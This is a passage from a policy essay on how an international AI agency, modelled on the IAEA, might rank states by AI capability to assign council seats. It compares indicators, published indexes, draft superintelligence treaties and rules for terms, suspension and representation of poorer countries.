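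Better indicators would be the number of technical staff, the number of frontier models they had tested before release, and whether they could publish their findings. The number of models tested depends partly on whether companies grant access. Without a law that compels access, even excellent British testers can examine an unreleased American model only if its developer agrees.

### Sorting the indicators

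The table sorts the AI indicators by how easily anyone could measure them, as the IAEA's experts did with theirs.

| Meaning | Countable | Needs a grade | Hard to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Models released | Whether a model is notable; how capable it is | Unreleased models |
| Compute | Known clusters and their performance | Whether a site is suitable for training | Smuggled chips; secret sites |
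| Inputs | Output of chips, memory and machines | How easily buyers could find another supplier | Spare capacity in a crisis |
| Research and people | Papers, patents, citations, researchers | Quality of laboratories | Knowledge that companies keep secret |
| Use | Share of people who use AI | How deeply firms rely on it | Effect on the economy |
| Safety testing | Staff, budget, models tested | Independence; access to models | Whether the tests would catch a dangerous model |

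Hardly any of the nuclear indicators were that hard to evaluate, but in AI every meaning of "advanced" has at least one indicator that is. Some of these matter more than the indicators that are easy to count. A power reactor is a large building that its owner has to license, whereas a company can keep its best model on its own servers without telling anyone. An agency that used only the easily counted indicators would learn a lot about published papers but little about the most capable systems. Inspections or compulsory reporting could provide more information about those systems, but the agency could order them only after it had been set up.

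### Which state a model or a data centre belongs to

Private companies build most leading models. Industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, so ranking states means deciding which state gets credit for each company's work.

Compilers of data on AI models use at least three rules to assign models to countries. Stanford HAI credits every country where an author's institution is based, so one model can count several times. Our World in Data uses the location of the authors' main organisation. Poleg divides a model equally among the countries involved. If teams at American, British and French institutions built a model together, France would get a whole model under Stanford HAI's rule and a third of one under Poleg's. Under Our World in Data's rule, France would get the whole model if the main organisation were there, and nothing otherwise.

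Counting models by a company's nationality rather than by where its staff work can make a large difference, as Google DeepMind shows. It is based in London and has staff in several countries, but belongs to an American company. Google released 12 notable models in 2025, and at most one was counted as British, because the United Kingdom had only one in total. The list seems to treat Google as American wherever its staff work. Counting by workplace would help Britain considerably, but companies would have to disclose who did what.

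*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, distinguishes between where a data centre is, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the company that supplies its chips. The study covers nine large cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions (groups of linked data centres), in 33 countries. Of these countries, 24 had equipment for training models.

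Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Counting by chip supplier would give the United States an even larger share, since Nvidia, Google and Amazon supply most of the world's AI compute.

France, for example, hosts data centres it does not fully control. *Sovereign Compute*, a blog essay, reports that Microsoft's French subsidiary told a Senate hearing in June 2025 that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France from the American authorities. American law can compel an American company to hand over data wherever it keeps them. But France can send inspectors to the site or cut off its electricity, which the United States cannot do.

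The right rule therefore depends on what the agency does. If it inspects data centres, it needs the cooperation of the states that host them, so it has reason to count by location. If it sets rules for developers, the government that can give orders to the company matters more.

Open-weight models complicate this further, because their developers publish the trained model and anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of their models this way, so a state with no AI laboratory can run advanced Chinese models on its own computers. Downloading models does not make a state advanced at building them, but a government could retrain one slightly, give it a national name and claim it as its own. The agency could count only models that a state's developers had trained from scratch, but it would often struggle to check this. Developers withheld the training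 code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

Most published data leave out unreleased models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months any ranking based on public releases would have missed the most capable model in the United States. A delay that long matters when a seat lasts only a year. Models that a government builds for its armed forces or intelligence services might never appear in the data.

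### Taiwan and the European Union

Taiwan would rank near the top on chip production and fairly well on other measures. It ranks 20th in Microsoft's figures on AI use, one place ahead of the United States. But Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations or most of its agencies, and China would oppose its admission to a new agency.

Leaving Taiwan out of the ranking would ignore the place that makes nearly all leading AI chips, while adding its output to China's would credit Beijing with factories it does not control. Neither choice would give the agency any influence over TSMC. The IAEA is a partial precedent. It stopped recognising the government in Taipei in 1971, when it accepted Beijing as the representative of China, but its inspectors have continued to apply safeguards in Taiwan. An AI agency could similarly inspect chip factories there, although Taiwan would then have to follow rules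 it had no vote on. The agency could also admit economies instead of states, as the World Trade Organization did when it accepted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory".

TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. Some of the company's output would gradually count as American if counted by location, but it would still count as Taiwanese if counted by ownership.

The European Union has the opposite problem, because it could take part easily but is not a state. Combining its members makes some figures much stronger. Germany, France, the Netherlands, Italy and Poland together have 1,461 data centres, more than three times as many as China. Combining members makes much less difference for frontier models, because France is the only EU member in Stanford HAI's list of leading places for 2025, with one model. Many of Stanford HAI's other figures are for "Europe", which is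 not the same as the EU.

The European Commission's AI Office, not national governments, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The EU might therefore have a stronger claim than most of its members to be advanced in safety testing, while the Netherlands has the claim in lithography. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization admits the EU alongside its member states, and either the EU or its members vote on a given matter, but not both. An AI agency could copy this voting rule, but it would also need a rule against counting the same laboratory for both France and the EU.

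### Two rankings that disagree

An agency could avoid choosing among these indicators by adopting a published ranking that combines them. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares nine indexes and reports. The two main rankings of countries' overall strength are Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and the Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media created and now publishes with The Observer, a British newspaper. The table compares their 2025 editions. The Stanford scores come from Republic World (2025) and the Global AI Index ranks from Taiwan News.

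| | Stanford | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Countries compared | 36 | 93 |
| Indicators | 23 | 108 |
| 1st | United States (78.6 points) | United States |
| 2nd | China (37.0) | China |
| 3rd | India (21.6) | Singapore |
| 4th | South Korea (17.2) | United Kingdom |
| 5th | United Kingdom (16.6) | South Korea |

India is third in Stanford's headline ranking but behind 16th-placed Taiwan in The Observer's index, mainly because the two treat size differently. Stanford's ranking uses totals, which favours a country with more than a billion people. The Observer's index combines totals with figures relative to a country's population and economy, according to SecurityInformed. Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* attributes Singapore's third place in that index partly to its "intensity", meaning its performance relative to its size.

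Stanford also publishes a per-head version, in which Luxembourg leads with 46.8 points, Singapore has 43.7 and the United States has 27.3, according to AIgazine. If the two versions were combined, Singapore would overtake the United States only when the per-head score counted for about four-fifths of the total. This helps explain why both rankings can agree on first place but disagree about third.

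The places below China are also close together, partly because of how Stanford calculates its scores. On each indicator, the 2024 method gives the best country 100 points, the worst zero, and everyone else a score in proportion:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If countries were scored on their notable models in 2025 and the lowest country had none, the United States would get 100 points, China 60, South Korea 10 and France 2. The American lead is so large that most other countries would fall in a narrow band near the bottom, where a small change in weights can move a country several places.

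The tool then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each field, and then of the fields themselves. Four senior members of the Stanford team each proposed weights from zero to ten, and the tool uses the median. Fattorini and colleagues thought education important, for example, but gave it a lower weight because the data covered some countries badly. That is reasonable in research, but a government that lost a seat would object that its best field had counted for less because other countries kept poor statistics. The website also lets users set their own weights, so any government could choose weights that favoured it.

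Stanford has even given countries different ranks for the same year. Its 2024 release ranked the United Kingdom third and India fourth for 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*. Its November 2025 release ranked them sixth and seventh for 2023, according to Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool*. Between the two releases, Stanford cut the number of indicators from 42 to 23 and merged education, workforce and diversity into one field called talent. AI Spectrum India suggests that this change suited India's strengths. But India ranked lower for 2023 under the new method than the old one, so its rise to third for 2024 is probably due more to new data.

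Governments could manipulate a few of the indicators at almost no cost. The 2024 version of Stanford's index gave credit for having a national AI strategy and for mentions of AI in parliament. WITSA, a technology industry association with its own index, found that strategies, training programmes and other things a government can buy or legislate do the least to distinguish countries from one another. Governments could also gain by withholding data. When a country had no figure for an indicator, Stanford's 2024 version used the median of all countries, so a state with a below-median figure would have scored better by not publishing it.

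## A designation rule for an AI agency, tested on current data

Two draft treaties to stop the development of superintelligence would reserve council seats for particular states. Unlike Article VI of the IAEA Statute, neither contains a test of which states are advanced. Public accounts of the other main proposals for an international AI body give little or no information about who would sit on its council.

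### Seats in existing proposals

The later of the two drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning the largest AI training runs under an Executive Council whose only members, at first, would be the United States and China. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the agreement's technical body. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the two countries' lead in AI as the reason for this arrangement. MIRI expects that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join the council later, but the draft leaves the choice to negotiation.

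The council proposed by Scher and colleagues only slightly resembles the Board of Governors, which they write that it "emulates". The Board has 35 members, most of them elected, and none has a veto. The council could, however, let other states join its discussions and see sensitive information without voting, much as the Board did with Ghana and Tunisia in 1962.

An earlier draft is closer to the IAEA model. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, proposes a council of 15 members with one vote each. Ten would be elected for two years, with an equitable geographic spread. The other five "designated seats" would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, whatever their standing in AI. The ten elected members would have exactly two-thirds of the votes, enough to appoint the agency's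 head even if all five permanent members objected. In the later draft, either of two states can block a decision.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for international institutions that can survive geopolitical rivalry. Its summary does not say which states would run them.

Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO's aims and headquarters but mentions no council or reserved seats. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, does not mention them either. It gives WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together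 and supporting open-source software. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. China would be the obvious beneficiary of seats for advanced states in such a group, but it hardly needs a guaranteed seat in an organisation that it started and hosts.

In September 2026 a group of governments called for international cooperation to keep AI under human control. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) reports that they and the European Union want to explore creating a body to set and enforce standards, so the question of seats is still open. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) counts 21 countries rather than 20 and notes that the United States and China did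 not take part.

The same week, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and incident reporting, with the United States in the lead. Ruberry (2026) covered the proposal in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. Naming the leader avoids any argument about criteria, but gives other states no way to qualify. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) instead proposes "a funded seat at the table for developing countries".

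### Ten places, three lists

Under Article VI's rule, an AI agency would designate the ten most advanced states, then add the leading state from each area not represented among the ten. The table applies the first step to three indicators, using the IAEA's areas.

Stanford's list of countries with notable models includes only six states for 2025, so the table adds the counts for 2023 and 2024 from earlier editions of its AI Index. The composite scores come from Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. The American and Chinese shares of compute cover known clusters. The other eight places for compute are a rough estimate based on sites that companies and governments have announced, and Canada, Finland, Malaysia or Norway could plausibly replace one of them. A dash means a state is outside the top ten.

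| State | Area | Notable models, 2023–2025 | Compute | Composite score | In how many lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | North America | 151 | 77.6% | 78.6 | **all three** |
| China | Far East | 60 | 10.8% | 37.0 | **all three** |
| South Korea | Far East | 6 | probable | 17.2 | **all three** |
| United Kingdom | Western Europe | 5 | probable | 16.6 | **all three** |
| United Arab Emirates | MESA | 3 | probable | 16.1 | **all three** |
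| France | Western Europe | 12 | probable | – | two |
| Canada | North America | 6 | – | 15.6 | two |
| Germany | Western Europe | 5 | probable | – | two |
| Singapore | SEAP | 3 | – | 16.4 | two |
| India | MESA | – | probable | 21.6 | two |
| Japan | Far East | – | probable | 16.0 | two |
| Israel | none | 5 | – | – | one |
| Saudi Arabia | MESA | – | probable | – | one |
| Spain | Western Europe | – | – | 16.4 | one |
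| **Areas still empty** | | 3 | 4 | 3 | |
| **Designated seats in all** | | **13** | **14** | **13** | |

Fourteen states appear in at least one list, but only five appear in all three. Whether the other nine get a seat depends on which indicator the agency uses. India ranks third in the composite ranking but would not be in the top ten if the agency counted models. France ranks third on models but is not on the composite list.

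Even some of the five are less secure than they look. The United Arab Emirates is on the first list because of three models, all from 2023, and Egypt had two that year. South Korea does much better than at the IAEA, where China and Japan keep it out of a designated seat. Russia, which has a designated seat at the IAEA, is on none of the lists.

Latin America, Eastern Europe and Africa have no state in any of the three lists, so each would get an area seat under all three. SEAP would also need one under the compute list. By model count, the African seat would go to Egypt, which has two models, while South Africa would have a good case on compute. The model count cannot be used to fill the Latin American and Eastern European seats, because no state in either area appears among the leading countries in those three years.

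Israel could take one of the ten worldwide places without belonging to an area. But if it later dropped out of the ten, it could not stand for election in an agency that copied the IAEA's system of area groups. The test-ban treaty avoids this problem with an annex that assigns every state to a region.

### Five places, and the gap after China

With five places, the United States and China are the only states certain to appear in every list.

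| | Frontier models | Compute | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | United States, China, France, Canada, South Korea | United States, China and three of several close rivals | United States, China, India, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| Areas still empty | 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 |
| Designated seats in all | 10 | 9 or 10 | 9 |

Halving the top group would not halve the number of designated seats, because more areas would need a seat of their own. The states that lost seats would be those that share an area with a higher-ranked state. Under the composite ranking, Japan and Canada would lose theirs because China and the United States already represent their areas. Singapore, with a score close to those of Japan and Canada, would return as the leading state in South East Asia and the Pacific. The IAEA's first Board had the same structure, with five leading states and five more from the remaining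 areas.

A cut-off at five or ten also falls among states that are hard to tell apart. On the composite ranking, the United Kingdom in fifth place and France in twelfth are 1.4 points apart, and Germany misses tenth place by less than half a point. The gaps at the top are much larger, with the United States more than 40 points ahead of China, and China 15 points ahead of India in third place. In 2025, the United States and China had up to 80 of the world's 95 notable models. They also have 88% of the computing power in known clusters, and all other states together have about as much as China.

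The figures suggest a top group of two, the United States and China, which is the council that MIRI proposes. MIRI's reasoning is based on how long competitors would take to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. An agreement to stop frontier development therefore needs these two countries most urgently, but other countries would also have to join before long.

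The size of the American lead over China depends on the measure. The United States has about seven times as much known compute, but in March 2026 its best model was less than 3% ahead on Stanford's comparison. On either measure, it would be easy to justify a seat for each of the top two, but much harder to justify giving them votes in proportion to their lead, because the two measures put that lead at such different sizes.

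### Ranking worldwide or by region

A worldwide ranking better fits the meaning of "most advanced" and lets seats move between countries as the technology moves. But the agency would have to compare Spain with Japan for the last places, where the data are least reliable.

Ranking states within regions, with a fixed number of seats for each region, avoids most of these comparisons. The 1999 amendment to the IAEA Statute, which has not entered into force, fits AI rather well. Of its 18 designated seats, two are for North America, four for Western Europe, three for the Far East, two for the Middle East and South Asia, and one for South East Asia and the Pacific. Those 12 seats would be enough for all 11 states that appear in at least two of the trial lists, with one of Western Europe's seats left over. The other six would go to Latin America, Eastern Europe and Africa, which have no state in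 any list.

Calling those six states "most advanced" would be using the phrase loosely, but their seats could still be useful if the agency needs cooperation on every continent. However, the number of seats per region might not keep matching AI capability. If Indonesia or Malaysia overtook Singapore, SEAP would still have only one designated seat, and Western Europe would keep its four even if its developers fell further behind.

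Another option, based on the gap in the data, would be to designate two states worldwide and one from each of the six areas that contain neither. The eight designated seats would be few enough for a small council. But South Korea would have no designated seat, although it is in all three lists and built more notable models in 2025 than any country except the United States and China. It would have to compete for an elected seat on equal terms with countries that had built nothing.

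### Published data or political judgement

A treaty could tie designation to a named source, such as a particular edition of a published ranking. States would then know in advance how to qualify, and the council could not quietly change the criteria after seeing which states would lose out. But the best sources on AI belong to private institutes, which can change their methods at any time. When Stanford revised its method, the United Kingdom's rank for the same year fell from third to sixth. A treaty should therefore fix the method as well as the source, and delay any revision until after the next round of designations.

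Political judgement has one advantage because governments know about things that published data leave out, including secret data centres and unreleased models. A council could take account of a military system that no institute had heard of. But other states could not check a government's claim about such a system, and the government might be reluctant to reveal its evidence.

Published figures could produce a shortlist, and the council could depart from it only with written reasons and a large majority. The rule should also treat small differences in score as ties. For example, the eight states from the United Kingdom to France on the composite ranking could rotate through six seats, which would be more honest than choosing among them by tenths of a point.

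### Who certifies the figures

If the outgoing council certifies the figures, its members judge their own claims. The agency's staff would be more neutral, but they depend on the same governments for their budget and might not want to tell one that it had dropped to eleventh.

Some AI proposals include bodies that could do the job instead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of advanced models. These institutes have the technical skill to judge the models, but they belong to governments with an interest in the result, and the network formed in 2024 did not include China. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a council for political decisions and a separate commission for scientific advice. Such a commission could certify how much compute each state has without deciding who gets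 a seat. If a state disputed the council's use of those figures, it could appeal to the full membership, as ILO members can.

An agency with inspection powers could eventually collect better data than any institute. Under the MIRI draft, states would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could check the entries, so the agency would have verified figures for national compute instead of rough estimates. A state that exaggerated its holdings to win a seat would risk getting caught.

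But the register would not exist until the treaty was in force, so negotiators would have to choose the first council by other means. They would probably name its members, as MIRI does, or leave the choice to a temporary body like the one that picked the IAEA's first designated members. The treaty could require the agency to recalculate the list once it had a full register. Without that requirement, the first members would have little reason to risk losing their seats.

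### How long a seat should last

Annual AI figures fluctuate a lot, which is a problem for one-year seats even though they seem suited to a fast-moving field. France had eight notable models in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2025. Germany had five in 2023 and has not appeared among the leading countries since. South Korea went from one model in 2024 to five in 2025. A council that chose members by a single year's count would have replaced some of them before they had settled in, partly because of what a few companies happened to release.

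Longer terms have the opposite problem, because a new developer can reach the frontier in two or three years. But the agency could set the length of the term separately from the period the data cover, for example by giving a state a one-year seat based on a three-year average. That would smooth out a bad year without protecting a state whose developers had stopped competing. It would still be slow to recognise a newcomer, so the agency might leave one seat open for a state that had risen quickly.

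### How a state loses its seat

A state should lose its seat when others clearly overtake it. To stop seats changing hands over tiny differences, a treaty could require a challenger to lead by a set margin or to stay ahead for two years running. The IAEA has no such rule, so a state can hold its seat until the Board declares another more advanced.

An AI agency would need a procedure for misconduct that is separate from its designation rule. The IAEA Board removed South Africa by naming Egypt as the more advanced state. With a power of suspension, it would not have needed that pretence. The problem could be worse in AI, because a state that secretly broke a treaty limit on training might move up the ranking with its illegal model. The agency would have to exclude such models from the count and be able to suspend the offender's vote.

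MIRI's draft would make suspension difficult. Its article on the council has no procedure for removing a member, and decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could block its own suspension. A better rule would exclude the accused state from the vote. Either country might refuse to sign a treaty with that rule, however, since the draft gives them control partly to get them to join.

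### Would designated seats reward racing?

Giving seats to states for building powerful models would probably give the United States and China very little extra incentive to build them, even though it seems to reward behaviour that an AI agency might exist to restrain. Both would qualify on any plausible indicator, and their commercial and military reasons to build better models already matter far more to them than a council seat.

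The incentive would be stronger for states near the cut-off. In the trial count, one more notable model would have tied Egypt with Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A government could pay for a model mainly to win a seat. One such project would not transform the race, but several would spread skills and hardware that the agency might want to control. Ranking states by compute might be worse, because it would reward them for buying chips.

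A treaty could offset this by attaching obligations to the seat. In the MIRI draft, members of the Executive Council pay the whole regular budget. ICT4Peace cites another model, the international rules for banks whose failure could endanger the financial system. Regulators publish a list of these banks and make them hold extra capital, so a bank has little reason to want to be listed. A treaty could likewise require designated members of an AI agency to accept earlier and more intrusive inspections than other states. This would deter governments that wanted only the prestige, but it might also deter a leading state that the agency needed.

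The agency could also give more weight to safety testing than to model building. Competition to hire the best testers would do much less harm than competition to train the largest model. The data on testing are still too poor to support a ranking, but the agency could improve them by setting common tests and publishing each institute's results.

### Would they entrench the leaders?

The IAEA's designated members have changed little since 1957. The trial lists suggest that an AI agency would have more turnover among its lower-ranked members, since a few models can move a country several ranks. The United States and China would be much harder to displace.

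A treaty that stopped frontier development would make this worse. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than developers used to train some leading models of 2025. No newcomer could lawfully overtake the United States or China by training a larger model, so a ranking based on past models would preserve the order that existed when the treaty took effect.

Supporters can reply that the treaty aims to stop anyone from getting ahead, so a frozen ranking is part of what states agree to. That aim justifies freezing the technology, but not giving the leading states permanent control over the rules. Once frontier training had stopped, the agency could switch to an indicator that remained informative, such as the amount of compute under inspection or the production of AI chips.

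An agency could also limit the power that comes with the seats. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists weighted votes, special majorities and permanent seats among the main options for designing such a body. An agency could guarantee leading states a place without giving them a veto, and let elected members outnumber them. The leading states would still be present whenever the council discussed their companies, which may be the protection they care about most.

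### Credit for companies a state does not control

A designated seat would go to a government, but private companies build the models and own most of the chips. The United Arab Emirates could qualify because of data centres that depend on American hardware, and the United Kingdom because of the work of American-owned Google DeepMind. In both cases, the United States might have more influence over the companies involved than the state with the seat.

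The objection matters less if the agency first decides whether it needs the states that host data centres, developers' home states, or both. If it needs both, it has reason to seat both, but it should not credit the same data centre to two governments.

The rule could also exclude any state without a law allowing it to inspect and stop its AI developers. This would keep out governments that have leading AI companies but no power over them. But it might also exclude the United States or China, which would leave the agency with little to supervise. It makes more sense to require designated members to pass such a law within a fixed time after taking their seats.

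Companies can also change a state's rank without its government doing anything. A country could lose its only frontier developer if a foreign firm bought the company or the company moved its headquarters abroad. Losing the seat would then be fair if the government had also lost its authority over the company, but premature if the staff and data centres were still in the country.

### The countries outside the room

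At WAICO's launch, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that every nation needed a seat at the table. No African or Latin American state is among the ten on any of the trial lists, which bears out his concern.

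Article VI's area seats would give each continent at least one place, but they would go to the most advanced state there, which might have more in common with the leading states than with its neighbours. Harm from AI, such as heavy job losses or criminals using it to attack hospitals, would not entitle a country to a designated seat.

At the IAEA, India complained that the advanced states would write rules mainly for other countries' reactors. An agency that limited frontier training would instead apply most of its rules to the states with the most advanced companies, so other states would worry more about weak rules than strict ones. If the leading states set the limit too high and a dangerous model escaped control, countries with no developers would suffer too. They would need enough votes to tighten the rules, which is a good reason to give elected members a majority.

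They would also have something to lose by staying out, because the MIRI draft denies states outside the agreement access to AI chips and other technology that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. A small country could have to choose between joining an agreement run by the United States and China and losing access to the hardware. The draft offers access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as an incentive to join, but no vote on what those uses should be.

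The funded seat that ICT4Peace proposes would help a government that wins election to a council but cannot send anyone able to read a technical report on a training run. The money would pay for experts, so the government could use its vote more effectively. It would not guarantee that a poor country won a seat, so an agency would need both the funding and enough elected seats for poor countries to win some.
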